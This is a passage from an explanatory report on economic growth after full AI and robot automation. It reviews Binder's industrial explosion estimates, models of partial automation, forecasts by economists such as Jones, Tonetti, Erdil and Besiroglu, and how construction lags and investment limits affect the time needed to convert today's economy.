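Binder therefore designs a solar system to reproduce quickly and last just one year. The panels are plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which robots roll out on the ground and staple down. Iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning iron ore into iron, supply power at night. Including storage and a 1,000-kilometre transmission line, the system generates as much energy as it took to make in about ten days. Binder finds that the system could double every 16 days after adding the energy needed to build the factories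 and the time needed to build everything. Other versions of the design double every 9 to 23 days.

The whole economy might still not double every few weeks. In the model with existing technology, even free energy raises the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because machine tools and steel then limit growth. Binder expects mining and smelting to keep up with the faster energy system, but he is less sure about robots, vehicles and chips, which have long, complicated supply chains.

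The energy design also relies on tandem perovskite solar cells, which nobody yet makes on a large scale, and on a battery catalyst that would have to last a year but has worked for only hundreds of hours in tests. Making the panels would exhaust current reserves of iodine and caesium after a few doublings of world power output, though seawater could supply iodine at a higher cost and other designs might avoid caesium.

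If the design works, energy needn't limit growth for long. But engineers would have to develop it first, so it is better evidence about the later years of a technology explosion than about its start.

### Robot doublings and Hanson's model

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who wrote Forethought's earlier analysis of the industrial explosion, divide it into three stages:

- **AI-directed human labour.** People still do the physical work, but AI tells them how to do it better. Physical output could rise tenfold within a few years.
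- **Fully autonomous robot factories.** Robots replace human workers and build more robots.
- **Nanotechnology.** Machines that work at the scale of molecules take over production, and the amount of physical labour could eventually double in days.

The tenfold gain in the first stage is hard to reconcile with the aggregate ceiling. If each dollar of capital kept producing what it does now, ten times the output would require ten times the capital. Even if capital grew 28% a year, with nothing left for consumption, that would take about eight years. The stage could go faster only if AI got far more output from existing equipment by directing its use. Running equipment for longer hours would help, but in Binder's calculation emergency use raises the growth rate by only about 40%.

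For the second stage, Forethought tentatively estimates that the number of robots would at first double in about a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling. The estimate assumes today's physical technology and abundant AI thinking. If robot technology didn't improve, the doubling time would stay the same, barring resource shortages. Better robots would shorten each doubling.

This agrees well with Binder's results, but the two estimates aren't fully independent, since Davidson commented on Binder's work. Forethought also calls its analysis a rough research note and says it is less confident than usual in the methods.

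Robot counts can also be a misleading guide to how fast an automated economy could grow. Production of humanoid robots already doubles every six months, because the industry is tiny and can buy its motors, metals and electricity from a huge economy run by people. Once robots have to make all these inputs themselves, their numbers can't keep growing faster than the mines, mills and power stations that supply them. Binder's maximum growth rate applies to that later period.

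The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar conclusion earlier, using a simpler model, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). In his model, machines at first do only the jobs where they have the greatest advantage over people, and human wages rise because the remaining workers become more productive. Once machines do most jobs, the number of workers, including machines, can grow as fast as industry can make computers. Economic growth then speeds up by a factor of ten or more, while wages may fall as quickly as computer prices.

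Hanson used a few broad categories of capital and labour and assumed that computers would keep getting cheaper. Binder used data on hundreds of industries and held technology fixed. Both found growth at least ten times faster than today's, which suggests that the result comes from their shared assumption that machines can fully replace workers. Their agreement is much weaker evidence for any particular doubling time.

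### Limits and criticism

Every rate in Binder's tables assumes full automation of at least construction, mining, utilities and manufacturing. This requires robots that can repair a rolling mill or wire a factory, but not robot doctors or babysitters. The calculation can't be used to predict when robots will be able to do the required industrial work.

It also measures physical output, and Binder avoids converting the results into GDP. In an economy where machines make almost everything, the prices of manufactured goods would fall so far that the conversion could mislead badly. A physical doubling every year is therefore not the same as explosive growth, which refers to world output. If the price of steel fell by half each time production doubled, the value of steel output wouldn't rise. Physical output is the better measure for judging whether laboratories and power plants could be built.

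Assuming fixed production methods can make the estimates too low, because engineers would adapt to the new prices, but it can also hide bottlenecks. The tables assume that doubling every input doubles output, with no loss from inexperienced suppliers or a shortage of good sites. Binder had capital data for only about 70 groups of industries, so he used the group average for each of the 398 industries. Data this coarse can't reveal a shortage of a single machine, such as the lithography tool used to make advanced chips. Binder doubts that chips would be the bottleneck, but he says he hasn't investigated them in detail.

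Robots have no row in the official tables, so he assumed that making a robot takes the same inputs as a mixture of 40% machinery, 30% electronics, 20% motor vehicles and 10% electrical equipment. An error in this assumption probably matters little, since robot manufacturing makes up only 1.4% of output at maximum growth.

Reaching the maximum growth rate also takes perfect coordination. The model works as if a single planner divided steel among mills, machine factories and building sites, and never built too much of anything. Real firms would have to guess what others were building. They might finish a robot factory a year before anyone could supply its gearboxes, and the idle factory would keep growth slower than physical limits allow.

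One reader questioned whether anyone would want so much output. People buy cars and houses at a limited rate, so their demand should limit growth as long as humans stay in control. Others answered that factories can build for other factories, and that states in an arms race or with vast construction projects could use any amount of steel. The first reader replied that those are special scenarios, not the normal course of an economy. The calculation does have a gap here, because it takes the decision to invest as given.

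A different critic thought the estimates were too slow. In a cruder analysis, he found that a self-reproducing machine shop could double in about five weeks if everything in it were five times smaller, because many industrial processes run faster at small scale. But some processes, such as heating, don't speed up in the same way, and he offered no industry data to support the figure.

The series also hasn't been through peer review at an academic journal. Its appendices contain much of the evidence on minerals, energy and other countries, and Binder says he wrote them with heavy AI assistance and that they are less polished than the main text. He has made one correction, in May 2026, adopting more realistic assumptions about robots and computing that moderately lowered the growth rates. The core calculation uses public data and a standard method, so other researchers could repeat it. The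 estimates in the appendices deserve less confidence until someone checks them.

Even if an estimate of the maximum growth rate is correct, actual growth may not come close to it. Moorhouse interviewed Binder about the series in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), and the person who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood".

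Binder partly accepts this. He says that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right. He is more confident about what would follow full automation. Governments could try to prevent an industrial explosion, but he expects that some country would allow it. This is a political judgement that input-output tables can't test. His reasons are that an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and would make its owners very rich.

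## What happens if some work is not automated

The growth rates in the previous section assume that robots can do every job in construction, mining, utilities and manufacturing. If robots could do most but not all of those jobs, firms would still need people, and the number of people can't double every year. Each extra machine would then add less output than the one before. How much this would slow growth depends on how much work is left for people and how easily other work can replace it.

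### Diminishing returns to machines

Divide the work in the economy into tasks that machines do and tasks that people do. The constant-elasticity function used earlier for research can combine them. At an elasticity of 0.5 it becomes:

1 ÷ Y = s ÷ M + (1 − s) ÷ H

- Y is output, M is the amount of work machines do, and H is the amount people do. All three equal 1 today.
- s is the share of today's costs that goes to the machines' tasks.

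Suppose machines do half of the work and the number of workers doesn't change. Doubling the number of machines raises output by 33%. Doubling it again adds 20%, and a third doubling adds 11%. As the number of machines grows without limit, s ÷ M approaches zero, 1 ÷ Y approaches one half, and output approaches only twice today's level.

The next table shows how the result changes when machines do more of the work. The last column assumes that all capital is used for the machines' tasks, that the capital-output ratio starts at 3, and that 5% of capital wears out each year.

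| Share of work done by machines | Output with ten times the machines | Output with unlimited machines | Growth of capital at ten times the machines, if all output is reinvested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times today's | 2 times | 1% a year |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times | 13% |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times | 26% |
| 100% | 10 times | No limit | 28% |

In the first row, ten times the capital produces less than twice the output, so the capital-output ratio rises from 3 to 16.5. Replacing worn-out machines then takes almost all of that output. Growth would stop below the ceiling, because no society can invest all of its output.

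The last row shows no diminishing returns because output under full automation is proportional to machine capital, as Coefficient Giving explains in a technical note. This holds unless land, energy or materials run short.

The last few percent of tasks matter most. Raising the share of tasks automated from 98% to 99% doubles the ceiling, as much as automating the first 50% does.

### Whether workers can move to the remaining tasks

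*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) derives the formula for those ceilings by assuming that nothing else in the economy changes, so people whose work is automated don't help with the rest. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) allows them to move to the remaining work. If machines take over 90% of the work and everyone moves to the other 10%, ten times as many people do it, and the ceiling rises from tenfold to a hundredfold.

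The elasticity matters just as much. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 instead of 0.5.

| Share of work done by machines | Elasticity 0.5, workers stay put | Elasticity 0.5, workers move | Elasticity 0.3, workers stay put | Elasticity 0.3, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 400 times | 3.6 times | 72 times |
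| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 7.2 times | 720 times |

Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. This holds even at an elasticity of zero, when nothing can replace that task, as long as everyone can learn to do it. That condition is a big one, because an accountant can't start wiring factories next month, though many could after a few years of training. So the "stay put" columns are a better guide to the first years of automation, and the "move" columns to later ones.

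The evidence on the elasticity between tasks is indirect, because economists have mostly measured how easily capital as a whole replaces labour as a whole. Jones and Tonetti cite a review with an average of 0.3 and newer estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. Erdil and Besiroglu use a different review, with a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87. But when labour gets expensive, firms also hand more tasks to machines, which raises the measured figure. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat such estimates as an upper limit on the elasticity between tasks. If they are right, Erdil and Besiroglu's ceilings are too high.

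### Fast growth below a ceiling

An economy can still grow very fast for a while even if its output has a ceiling. At the threshold for explosive growth, 30% a year, output doubles in under three years, rises tenfold in about nine and rises a hundredfold in about 18. If the ceiling on output is ten times its starting level, explosive growth could therefore last most of a decade, provided that machines take over the work quickly and firms can build enough of them.

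Growth in output would help pay for research even if its ceiling were low. If output only doubled by the end of the compressed decade, physical research spending would take 29% of output instead of 58%.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider this one of the weaker arguments for explosive growth. The ceilings assume unlimited machine work, but if AI added only nine times as much work as people now do, output could rise at most tenfold, even with every task automated. The rise could also take so long that annual growth never reached 30%.

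The gains from automation come late. If machines took over another 1% of today's work every year, growth would be slow for decades and then extremely fast as the last bottlenecks disappeared. Midway through, automation would appear to be having little effect.

### Forecasts of slow growth

In the best-known model of this kind, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treat AI as the latest stage of a long process of automation. Some tasks are essential and hard to improve, so they take up a growing share of the economy's spending and hold back growth, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. Growth can stay moderate even when machines do nearly everything. But it could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas, and under some conditions automating research could have the same effect.

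Charles Jones has since developed the idea under the name "weak links". *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that growth won't speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of these links. His historical evidence is that American income per person has grown about 2% a year for 150 years. According to Conversable Economist's account of his work, *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), electricity, antibiotics and the internet didn't change that rate, and neither did a 100-million-fold rise in the computing power on a person's desk since the early 1970s.

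Jones and Tonetti calculate the one-time gain in output if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while the rest of the economy stayed the same. Software is about 2% of American output, so infinitely productive software would raise output by 2% at an elasticity of 0.5. Cognitive work is about a third of output, and making it infinitely productive would raise output by less than a fifth at their preferred elasticity of 0.3.

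They also estimate how much automation contributed to past growth. Machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs, so growth comes largely from moving tasks from people to machines. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost at least 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023.

Their simulations of the future allow growth to feed on itself, because automation also speeds up research:

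- If AI continues the pattern of American business as a whole, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075.
- If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060. (No real economy can do this, but it means that growth keeps accelerating for as long as the model applies.)

In a third case, people have to do 5% of tasks forever. Growth eventually slows to the rate at which people improve at those tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that this rate has been close to zero in American business since 1950.

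These results depend on a measurement that Jones and Tonetti call "heroic". They had an AI system, OpenAI's Deep Research, list each industry's tasks and judge decade by decade which ones machines had taken over. If tasks were really automated at half the pace it reported, the estimated gap between how fast machines and people improved in American business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The paper is also a preliminary draft. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), which seems to describe another version, reports that growth in the fastest scenario reaches 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks general-purpose AI will take over the last tasks sooner than a century of special-purpose machines would suggest.

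In 2021, the economist William Nordhaus published tests of whether growth was about to explode. In one version of his argument, growth explodes when machines can easily replace workers, with an elasticity of substitution above 1. Capital's share of income should then rise and productivity growth should speed up. His tests suggested that an explosion was not near.

Jones and Tonetti's figures are mixed evidence on the same question. Capital's share of income in American business was 42% in 2023, above its average of 35% since 1950. But the share of income paid for computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even as computing became vastly more plentiful. One would expect this if computing were a poor substitute for everything else.

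Tests like these could miss a coming explosion. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which work generates data that train AI to do more of the work. A long tail of tasks stays with people, but growth still becomes explosive once the economy can accumulate capital. This happens even if the overall elasticity of substitution between capital and labour isn't above 1 beforehand, because machines keep taking on more tasks.

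Daron Acemoglu made the lowest of the prominent forecasts. In 2024 he estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, or about 1% in total. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices and estimated 0.7 points a year. Binder objects that the 1% figure essentially holds AI at its 2023 abilities for ten years. The figure may be reasonable for those systems, but it isn't evidence about an economy in which machines can do most work.

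### Forecasts of faster growth

Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek reviewed economic models of advanced AI and found outcomes ranging from a moderate acceleration to output that approaches infinity in finite time. The results depend mainly on how well capital can replace labour and whether AI also automates research. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Korinek and Donghyun Suh later modelled a scenario in which full automation takes 20 years and growth rises from about 2% to 18% a year. That is far above historical rates but still below the threshold for explosive growth.

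The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo assumes that AI can do any task given enough computing power, which would rule out Jones's permanent weak links. He divides work into two kinds, as Fortune (2026) explains. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science, is essential for growth. The economy can expand without supplementary work, such as hospitality and crafts. On Restrepo's assumption, computers eventually take over all the bottleneck work, but people may keep much of the supplementary work because using computers for it isn't worthwhile. If this is right, the work people keep wouldn't slow a technology explosion.

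Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, questions whether physical work fits this picture. Moravec's paradox is that many things people do easily, such as walking and handling objects, are hard for machines. In Bara's model, physical tasks can require far more computing than mental ones, and some can be impossible to automate. If even one of those impossible tasks is a bottleneck, people keep a lasting share of income, and growth depends partly on how fast the number of workers and their productivity rise.

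In Bara's numerical example, computers take over mental work after about 12 years and physical work after about 92. These dates deserve little weight. The example assumes that computing grows 22% a year, while the supply of AI chips has recently more than tripled each year. It also seems to treat the world's computing power per second as the total for a year, which understates the yearly total by a factor of about 30 million. These problems don't affect the general point that a single essential job robots can't do is enough to bring back diminishing returns.

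### Nine objections to explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu rate nine objections by how likely each one is to block explosive growth. "Unlikely" means a probability of 10% to 33%, and "very unlikely" means 1% to 10%.

| Objection | Chance that it blocks explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or other inputs run short | Unlikely |
| Automation is slow | Unlikely |
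| Developers can't make AI reliable enough to use widely | Unlikely |
| Official statistics fail to record the growth | Unlikely |
| Research is harder than expected | Very unlikely |
| People prefer goods and services from other people | Very unlikely |
| Earlier technologies didn't speed up growth | Very unlikely |
| The laws of physics limit production | Very unlikely |

On regulation, they point out that England banned skilled workers from emigrating and firms from exporting machinery during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers got both out anyway, and Parliament had dropped the bans by the 1840s. They estimate that energy use could grow about 1,000-fold and built-up land about 100-fold before reaching the Earth's limits. They also argue from past growth rates that slow investment is unlikely to be the obstacle either.

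They find slow automation a more convincing objection than most, especially if general-purpose robots turn out to be very hard to make. But the delay would have to be long to prevent explosive growth. In their example, a 10,000-fold rise in output would stay below the threshold if it took 80 years. They think 30 to 40 years is about the slowest plausible transition from AI's first large economic effects to full automation.

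Unreliable AI would have much the same effect as work that machines can't do, because people would have to supervise it. Erdil and Besiroglu say this could plausibly block explosive growth if people had to keep a quarter of all tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks was about one third, though they consider both numbers pessimistic. Even then, output could rise eightfold if workers moved to the tasks that weren't automated. They use the same arithmetic to answer the objection that people may prefer services provided by humans.

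Nine objections that are each unlikely to block explosive growth could together be likely to block it. If each "unlikely" objection had a 20% chance of doing so, each "very unlikely" one had a 5% chance, and all were independent, there would be only a 27% chance that none of them did. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections aren't independent, since AI good enough to get around one bottleneck would probably get around others too. They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not (33% to 66%) if AI can do nearly all work, and they consider anything below 20% unreasonably low. A forecast for the whole century is a much weaker claim than one for the first ten years after AI can do researchers' thinking.

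Binder replies to economists that forecasting slow growth amounts to forecasting that full automation won't happen. This fits Acemoglu's estimate and Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario well, but it doesn't answer the objections about regulation or scarce land, which could also apply to a fully automated economy. Partial automation also allows a wide range of outcomes. With machines doing 95% of the work, the ceilings in the earlier table range from 3.6 to 400 times today's output.

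Full automation requires robots that are cheap enough as well as capable enough. In Farboodi and colleagues' model, people keep some tasks that machines could do, because people do them more cheaply. So Binder is only partly right to call the prediction of slow growth "a claim about technology rather than economics".

### How far physical work is from automation

Robots still can't do most of the physical work that Binder's growth rates require. In August 2026 he wrote that current systems could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers, and that large language models could operate robot arms and fly drones. Folding laundry is much easier than repairing a rolling mill. Most buyers of humanoid robots still want them for research or marketing, which also suggests that the robots can't yet do most of this work.

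Binder argues that robots are limited by their control, not their machinery. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for more than half a century, but they couldn't see or think, so engineers had to program every movement in advance. Machines already do skilled work when people control them. Operators have handled radioactive material by remote control since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate through robots. Amputees farm and weld with simple hooks that have no sense of touch, which suggests that robots don't need perfect hands.

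If this is right, physical work could be automated soon after AI can do all remote work, because such an AI would already be good at spatial reasoning and real-time control. But Binder argues for an industrial explosion, and even he admits that current AI isn't close to that level. His own attempts to automate his job have failed. Remote control also shows only that a machine can do a job at some price. Firms have mostly used it where a person couldn't be present, such as deep underwater.

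The historical pace of automation gives some idea of how unusual a rapid change would be. By Jones and Tonetti's estimate, machines did about a third of the tasks in American business in 1950, and each year since then they have taken over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did. That implies that people now do about a fifth of them. (This is a count of tasks, many of them done by hand centuries ago. People's share of costs is much higher, because the remaining tasks are the expensive ones.)

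If the human share of tasks fell by 1.7% a year, it would take about 80 years to go from 20% to 5%. At the computer industry's rate of 4.2%, it would take about 33. Getting there within ten years would require a fall of about 14% a year across the whole economy, more than three times the computer industry's rate. Past rates may be a poor guide, though, because engineers had to design most earlier machines for a single job. A control system that worked in many kinds of machine could spread much faster.

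## How long it would take to convert today's economy

Even if robots learned to do all physical work, industry couldn't grow at its maximum rate straight away. Binder estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year, but that economy would consist mostly of construction, machinery and metals. Today's economy produces mainly services and consumer goods. Converting it would take years, which could use up much of a compressed decade.

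Automated factories can make equipment for more factories, so society wouldn't have to fund a whole new capital stock from present output. Investors would have to pay for the first factories, and reinvestment could pay for most of the rest. At today's level of investment, replacing the world's capital, which is worth about three years of output, would take 12 years even if all investment went toward it.

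### Growing from a small start

Suppose investors build a group of mines, factories and power plants that robots run entirely. This automated sector reinvests everything it makes, so its capital, K, grows at the maximum growth rate, g. Each year the investors also add a share, f, of the existing economy's output, Y:

dK/dt = g × K + f × Y

If the sector starts from nothing and Y stays constant, its capital after t years is:

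K = (f × Y ÷ g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

The sector has as much capital as the existing economy when K equals k × Y, where k is the capital-output ratio. Y then cancels, which leaves the time needed:

T = (1 ÷ g) × ln(1 + g × k ÷ f)

At that point total output has roughly doubled, because the old economy is still running alongside the new one. The table gives T in years for a capital-output ratio of 3.

| Share of output invested from outside | Growth rate of 0.3 | Growth rate of 0.6 | Growth rate of 1.2 |
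|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.9 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 1% | 15.0 | 8.7 | 4.9 |
| 0.1% | 22.7 | 12.5 | 6.8 |

The growth rate affects the conversion time much more than the outside investment does. At a growth rate of 0.6, cutting the investment from 13% of output to 0.1% makes the conversion take less than three times as long. Each tenfold cut adds only 3.8 years, because that is how long the sector takes to grow tenfold by itself.

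Outside investors would pay for only a small part of the final capital stock. If they invested 1% of world output, they would spend about $1.3 trillion a year for 8.7 years, or $11 trillion in total, and end up with capital worth $384 trillion. If they invested 13%, they would reach the same amount of capital in about half the time but spend about $75 trillion.

The 13% comes from the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, where Binder introduces this calculation. American private investment is about 18% of output, and 13 percentage points of that go to structures, equipment and housing. He treats 13% as a rough upper limit. It is probably too high, because if investors diverted all of this money, nobody would replace the old economy's worn-out buildings and machines. If 5% of the old stock wore out each year, about a fifth of it would be gone after 4.5 years. If investors diverted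 a more sustainable 3% of output, the conversion would take 6.9 years.

A capital-output ratio of 3, on the other hand, is cautious. Capital that grows at a rate of 0.6 has to produce at least 60 cents of new capital each year per dollar of existing capital, so the automated sector would need at most $1.67 of capital for each dollar of output. It would match the old economy's output well before it had as much capital. Using 1.67 in the formula cuts the shortest time in the middle column from 4.5 years to 3.6.

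One of the formula's two much bigger assumptions is that automation is complete on the first day, with no essential jobs left for people. In practice, automation would probably arrive in stages. Anything useful that people built during the first of Forethought's stages, when AI directs human workers, would give the automated sector a head start. If the sector already had capital worth 10% of a year's output, the time needed at 1% outside investment would fall from 8.7 years to 5.4.

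The other assumption is that investors can buy whatever the new sector needs. But machinery and primary metals together make up less than 2% of American output. If investors tried to spend 13% of output mainly on machines and steel, they would drive up prices long before they got the equipment. One country could import some of it, but the world as a whole can't, so the machinery and steel industries would have to expand first.

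### Converting the economy industry by industry

Binder's transition model includes this limit. It starts with the actual mix of American industries and finds the fastest route to the mix that grows at the maximum rate. He uses tables with 71 industries instead of 398 because the larger set would take too long to solve. With plants running day and night, the coarser tables lower the maximum growth rate from 0.79 to 0.71.

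An imaginary planner decides at every moment how much each industry produces and how much new capacity it builds. The planner has to follow these rules:

- No industry can produce more than its existing plants allow, though it can leave plants idle.
- New capital can use only what remains after industries have used up materials, replaced worn-out equipment and supplied consumers.
- Consumption and net exports stay at today's levels, so living standards don't fall.

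The planner also needs a goal, but the choice makes little difference. A planner who wants as much electricity as possible in ten years should first build up the fastest-growing mix of industries, then switch to power stations near the end. A planner who wants shoes should do almost the same, but switch to shoe factories instead. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long journey will similarly go out of the way to reach a motorway and leave it only near the destination.

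In the model, machinery and metals double within months because the economy now makes so little of either compared with what rapid growth requires. Construction takes somewhat longer. Utilities, which are mainly electricity, take longest. Power is already a large industry, so the planner can't expand it much by moving resources from elsewhere. Power also requires a lot of equipment. By Binder's figures, the present American grid has $7.60 of capital for every dollar of yearly output.

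Every other industry uses energy, so Binder treats utilities as the best single measure of the economy's physical size. The table shows how many years utilities take to grow if new capital becomes productive immediately.

| Growth in utilities | Free labour, current plant use | Robots and computing included, current plant use | Robots and computing included, plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
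| Twofold | 4.1 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Fourfold | 5.8 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| Eightfold | 7.2 | 7.7 | 4.9 |

Providing the robots and computing adds only a few months. Running plants day and night shortens the first doubling by almost two years, because the planner immediately gets more steel and machinery from existing factories.

With plants running day and night, the first doubling takes 2.4 years, the second 1.4 and the third 1.1, which is close to the one year that the maximum growth rate implies. By then the economy has nearly finished changing its mix of industries.

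The supply of robots doesn't slow the conversion in the model. With day-and-night operation, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches the hundreds of millions by the eighth. Binder finds this roughly compatible with Denain and Rivière's estimates of how fast factories could make humanoids, although companies would need some extra time at the start to build the first factories.

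Binder tested whether the planner could save time by scrapping buildings and machines that an automated economy doesn't need and reusing their parts. This saved at most a few months, even if nearly everything was reusable. The United States has about $50 trillion of fixed assets, including a great deal of housing and shops, but most of this capital makes things people still want, and a house contains little that helps to build a steel mill. Postponing purchases of durable consumer goods doesn't help much either, since these are less than 2% of consumption.

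Like Binder's maximum growth rates, these results assume perfect coordination and can miss a shortage of a single product. For example, the official category for large power transformers also includes refrigerators and light bulbs, so the model can count spare capacity for making refrigerators as capacity for making transformers.

Binder mentions two further simplifications. The first is ignoring delays. Investors might hesitate before redirecting their money, and robot crews would need time to get good at construction, both of which would slow the conversion. The second is starting from the present economy. By the time robots could do everything, companies would probably have built many more chip plants, robot factories and power stations, which would shorten the conversion.

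### How lags and saving change the answer

New capital doesn't start producing immediately, and people would want to consume some of the extra output. Binder therefore also ran the model with construction lags and a limit on the share of output that the economy invests. In this table, the first number is how many years utilities take to double, and the second is how many they take to reach four times today's size. Plants run day and night in every case.

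| Largest share of output invested | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.4, 3.8 | 4.1, 6.0 | 5.6, 7.8 |
| 50% | 2.6, 4.5 | 4.3, 6.6 | 5.8, 8.4 |
| 30% | 3.8, 6.6 | 5.3, 8.5 | 6.7, more than 10 |

Binder considers four to five years the most plausible range for the first doubling. Investing more than about 70% of output doesn't speed it up, because by then the limit is how fast capital-goods industries can expand. Production data can't show how much people would actually invest.

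With a half-year lag and 50% investment, the second doubling takes 2.3 years. If later doublings took the same time, utilities would be about 11 times today's size after ten years. With a one-year lag and 30% investment, they would be between two and four times as large as today.

This difference affects the share of output that research would take. The earlier estimate was that physical spending on a compressed century of research would reach 58% of today's output by the end of the decade. If the whole economy grew as much as utilities do in the faster case, that spending would be about 5% of output by then. In the slower case, it would be between 15% and 29%.

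The starting point of the ten years also matters. MacAskill and Moorhouse start counting when AI can do researchers' thinking, while Binder starts when robots can do all industrial work. If these happened together, the economy could convert itself in time to pay for the later, more expensive research. If robots came five years later, the first doubling would finish near the end of the decade, even in the faster case. The laboratories would then have to rely mainly on ordinary investment for most of the decade.

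### Why waiting costs so much

A construction lag is the time between committing resources to new capital and that capital becoming productive. At today's growth rates, the lag adds only modestly to the cost of capital. With interest at 5% a year, waiting two years for a factory adds about 10% to its effective cost. But if the economy could grow at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year, the same resources used elsewhere could have grown almost fivefold in those two years.

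A one-sector economy shows the effect on growth. Let u be the growth rate without any lag, and suppose that output becomes working capital only after τ years. The capital added today then depends on how much capital there was τ years ago:

dK(t)/dt = u × K(t − τ)

If capital grows steadily at a rate g, the stock τ years ago was smaller by a factor of e^(−gτ). This gives:

g = u × e^(−g × τ)

The growth rate appears on both sides of the equation because the same lag slows growth more when the economy is growing faster. For example, an economy that would grow at 0.8 a year without a lag would grow at 0.59 with a six-month lag and 0.38 with a two-year lag.

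Better machines raise growth less when lags are long. Doubling u from 0.8 to 1.6 doubles growth if there is no lag. With a five-year lag, the same doubling raises growth only from 0.24 to 0.32.

The lag is shorter than the full construction time because builders use materials throughout construction. If a factory takes a year to build and the spending is spread evenly, the average dollar is spent about six months before the factory is finished. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives growth rates for several lags, and the next table combines these rates with actual construction times. The rates assume day-and-night operation and a wait of about five weeks for equipment.

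| Construction time for all structures | Comparable project today | Average wait | Maximum growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Tesla's Shanghai car factory, built in 168 days | 3 months | 0.70 |
| 1 year | A fairly quick ordinary factory | 6 months | 0.66 |
| 2 years | A slow ordinary factory | 1 year | 0.59 |
| 4 years | A slow leading-edge chip plant | 2 years | 0.48 |

If every structure took as long to build as a slow chip plant, the economy would still double about every 17 months. Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could finish most structures in three to six months. His transition results don't depend on construction being that fast, since a half-year lag allows about a year of construction.

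Power stations can take longer to bring online than factories. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia, which started operating in 2023 and 2024, each took about ten years to build. Solar farms and gas plants are much faster to build, but American developers commonly wait several years for permission to connect a new plant to the grid. Binder applies the same lag to every industry, so he assumes that power stations come online as quickly as factories. This is a serious weakness because utilities set the pace in his model.

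In the third part of the series, he gives each industry its own lags, but only for the maximum growth rate. He bases these lags on production time rather than current delivery times. A large power transformer, for example, takes about three months to make, although buyers may wait years for delivery. He also removes all the time spent on permits and other regulation. He keeps the physical minimums, such as the time concrete needs to harden and the months of adjustment a new chip plant needs before most of its chips work.

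Leaving out queues makes sense once an economy has built enough transformer factories, but less so in the first few years, when buyers would be competing for the output of existing factories. The assumption that regulation is removed is a political one. If permits and grid connections still took as long as they do now, the estimate of four to five years for the first doubling would be too optimistic.

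### Delays in investment

Erdil and Besiroglu test the same problem with a different formula. Instead of making all new capital wait for a fixed time, they let investment adjust gradually. When savings rise, some of the money becomes working capital quickly and the rest follows over several years:

dK/dt = I

dI/dt = η × (S − I)

I is the investment that actually adds to the capital stock, S is what people save, and η controls how quickly the first catches up with the second. The average delay is 1 ÷ η years. If savings are a constant share of output and output is proportional to capital, steady growth is:

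g = η × (√(1 + 4 × u ÷ η) − 1) ÷ 2

As before, u is the growth rate without delays. The two formulas give similar results for short delays, as this table shows for u = 0.8.

| Average delay | Growth with a fixed lag | Growth with gradual adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| 1 year | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| 2 years | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 5 years | 0.24 | 0.31 |

Gradual adjustment slows growth less when delays are long because some of the capital arrives early. With a five-year delay, whether growth passes the threshold for explosive growth of 30% a year (a continuous rate of 0.26) depends on the formula used.

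Erdil and Besiroglu think real delays average a few years. In their example, where η equals u, growth falls to 62% of its undelayed rate. They conclude that this reduction is small compared with their other uncertainties and safe to ignore.

That is reasonable for their question of whether growth will become explosive at some point this century, but less so for forecasting a single decade, because the difference compounds. At a rate of 0.6, an economy would grow about 400-fold in ten years. At 62% of that rate, it would grow about 41-fold. A laboratory that assumed the higher rate when planning to buy equipment in the fifth year would find an economy about a third as large as it expected.

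They also cite China as a precedent. Its economy grew about 10% a year while it was catching up with richer countries, and about 15% in its best years. Explosive growth would need twice that peak rate, but AI would help plan and build, so they don't find the required speed implausible. However, China could buy advanced machinery from countries that already made it, which the world as a whole can't do. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how fast people can build than of how fast they can expand the supply of equipment.

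### Copper and other metals

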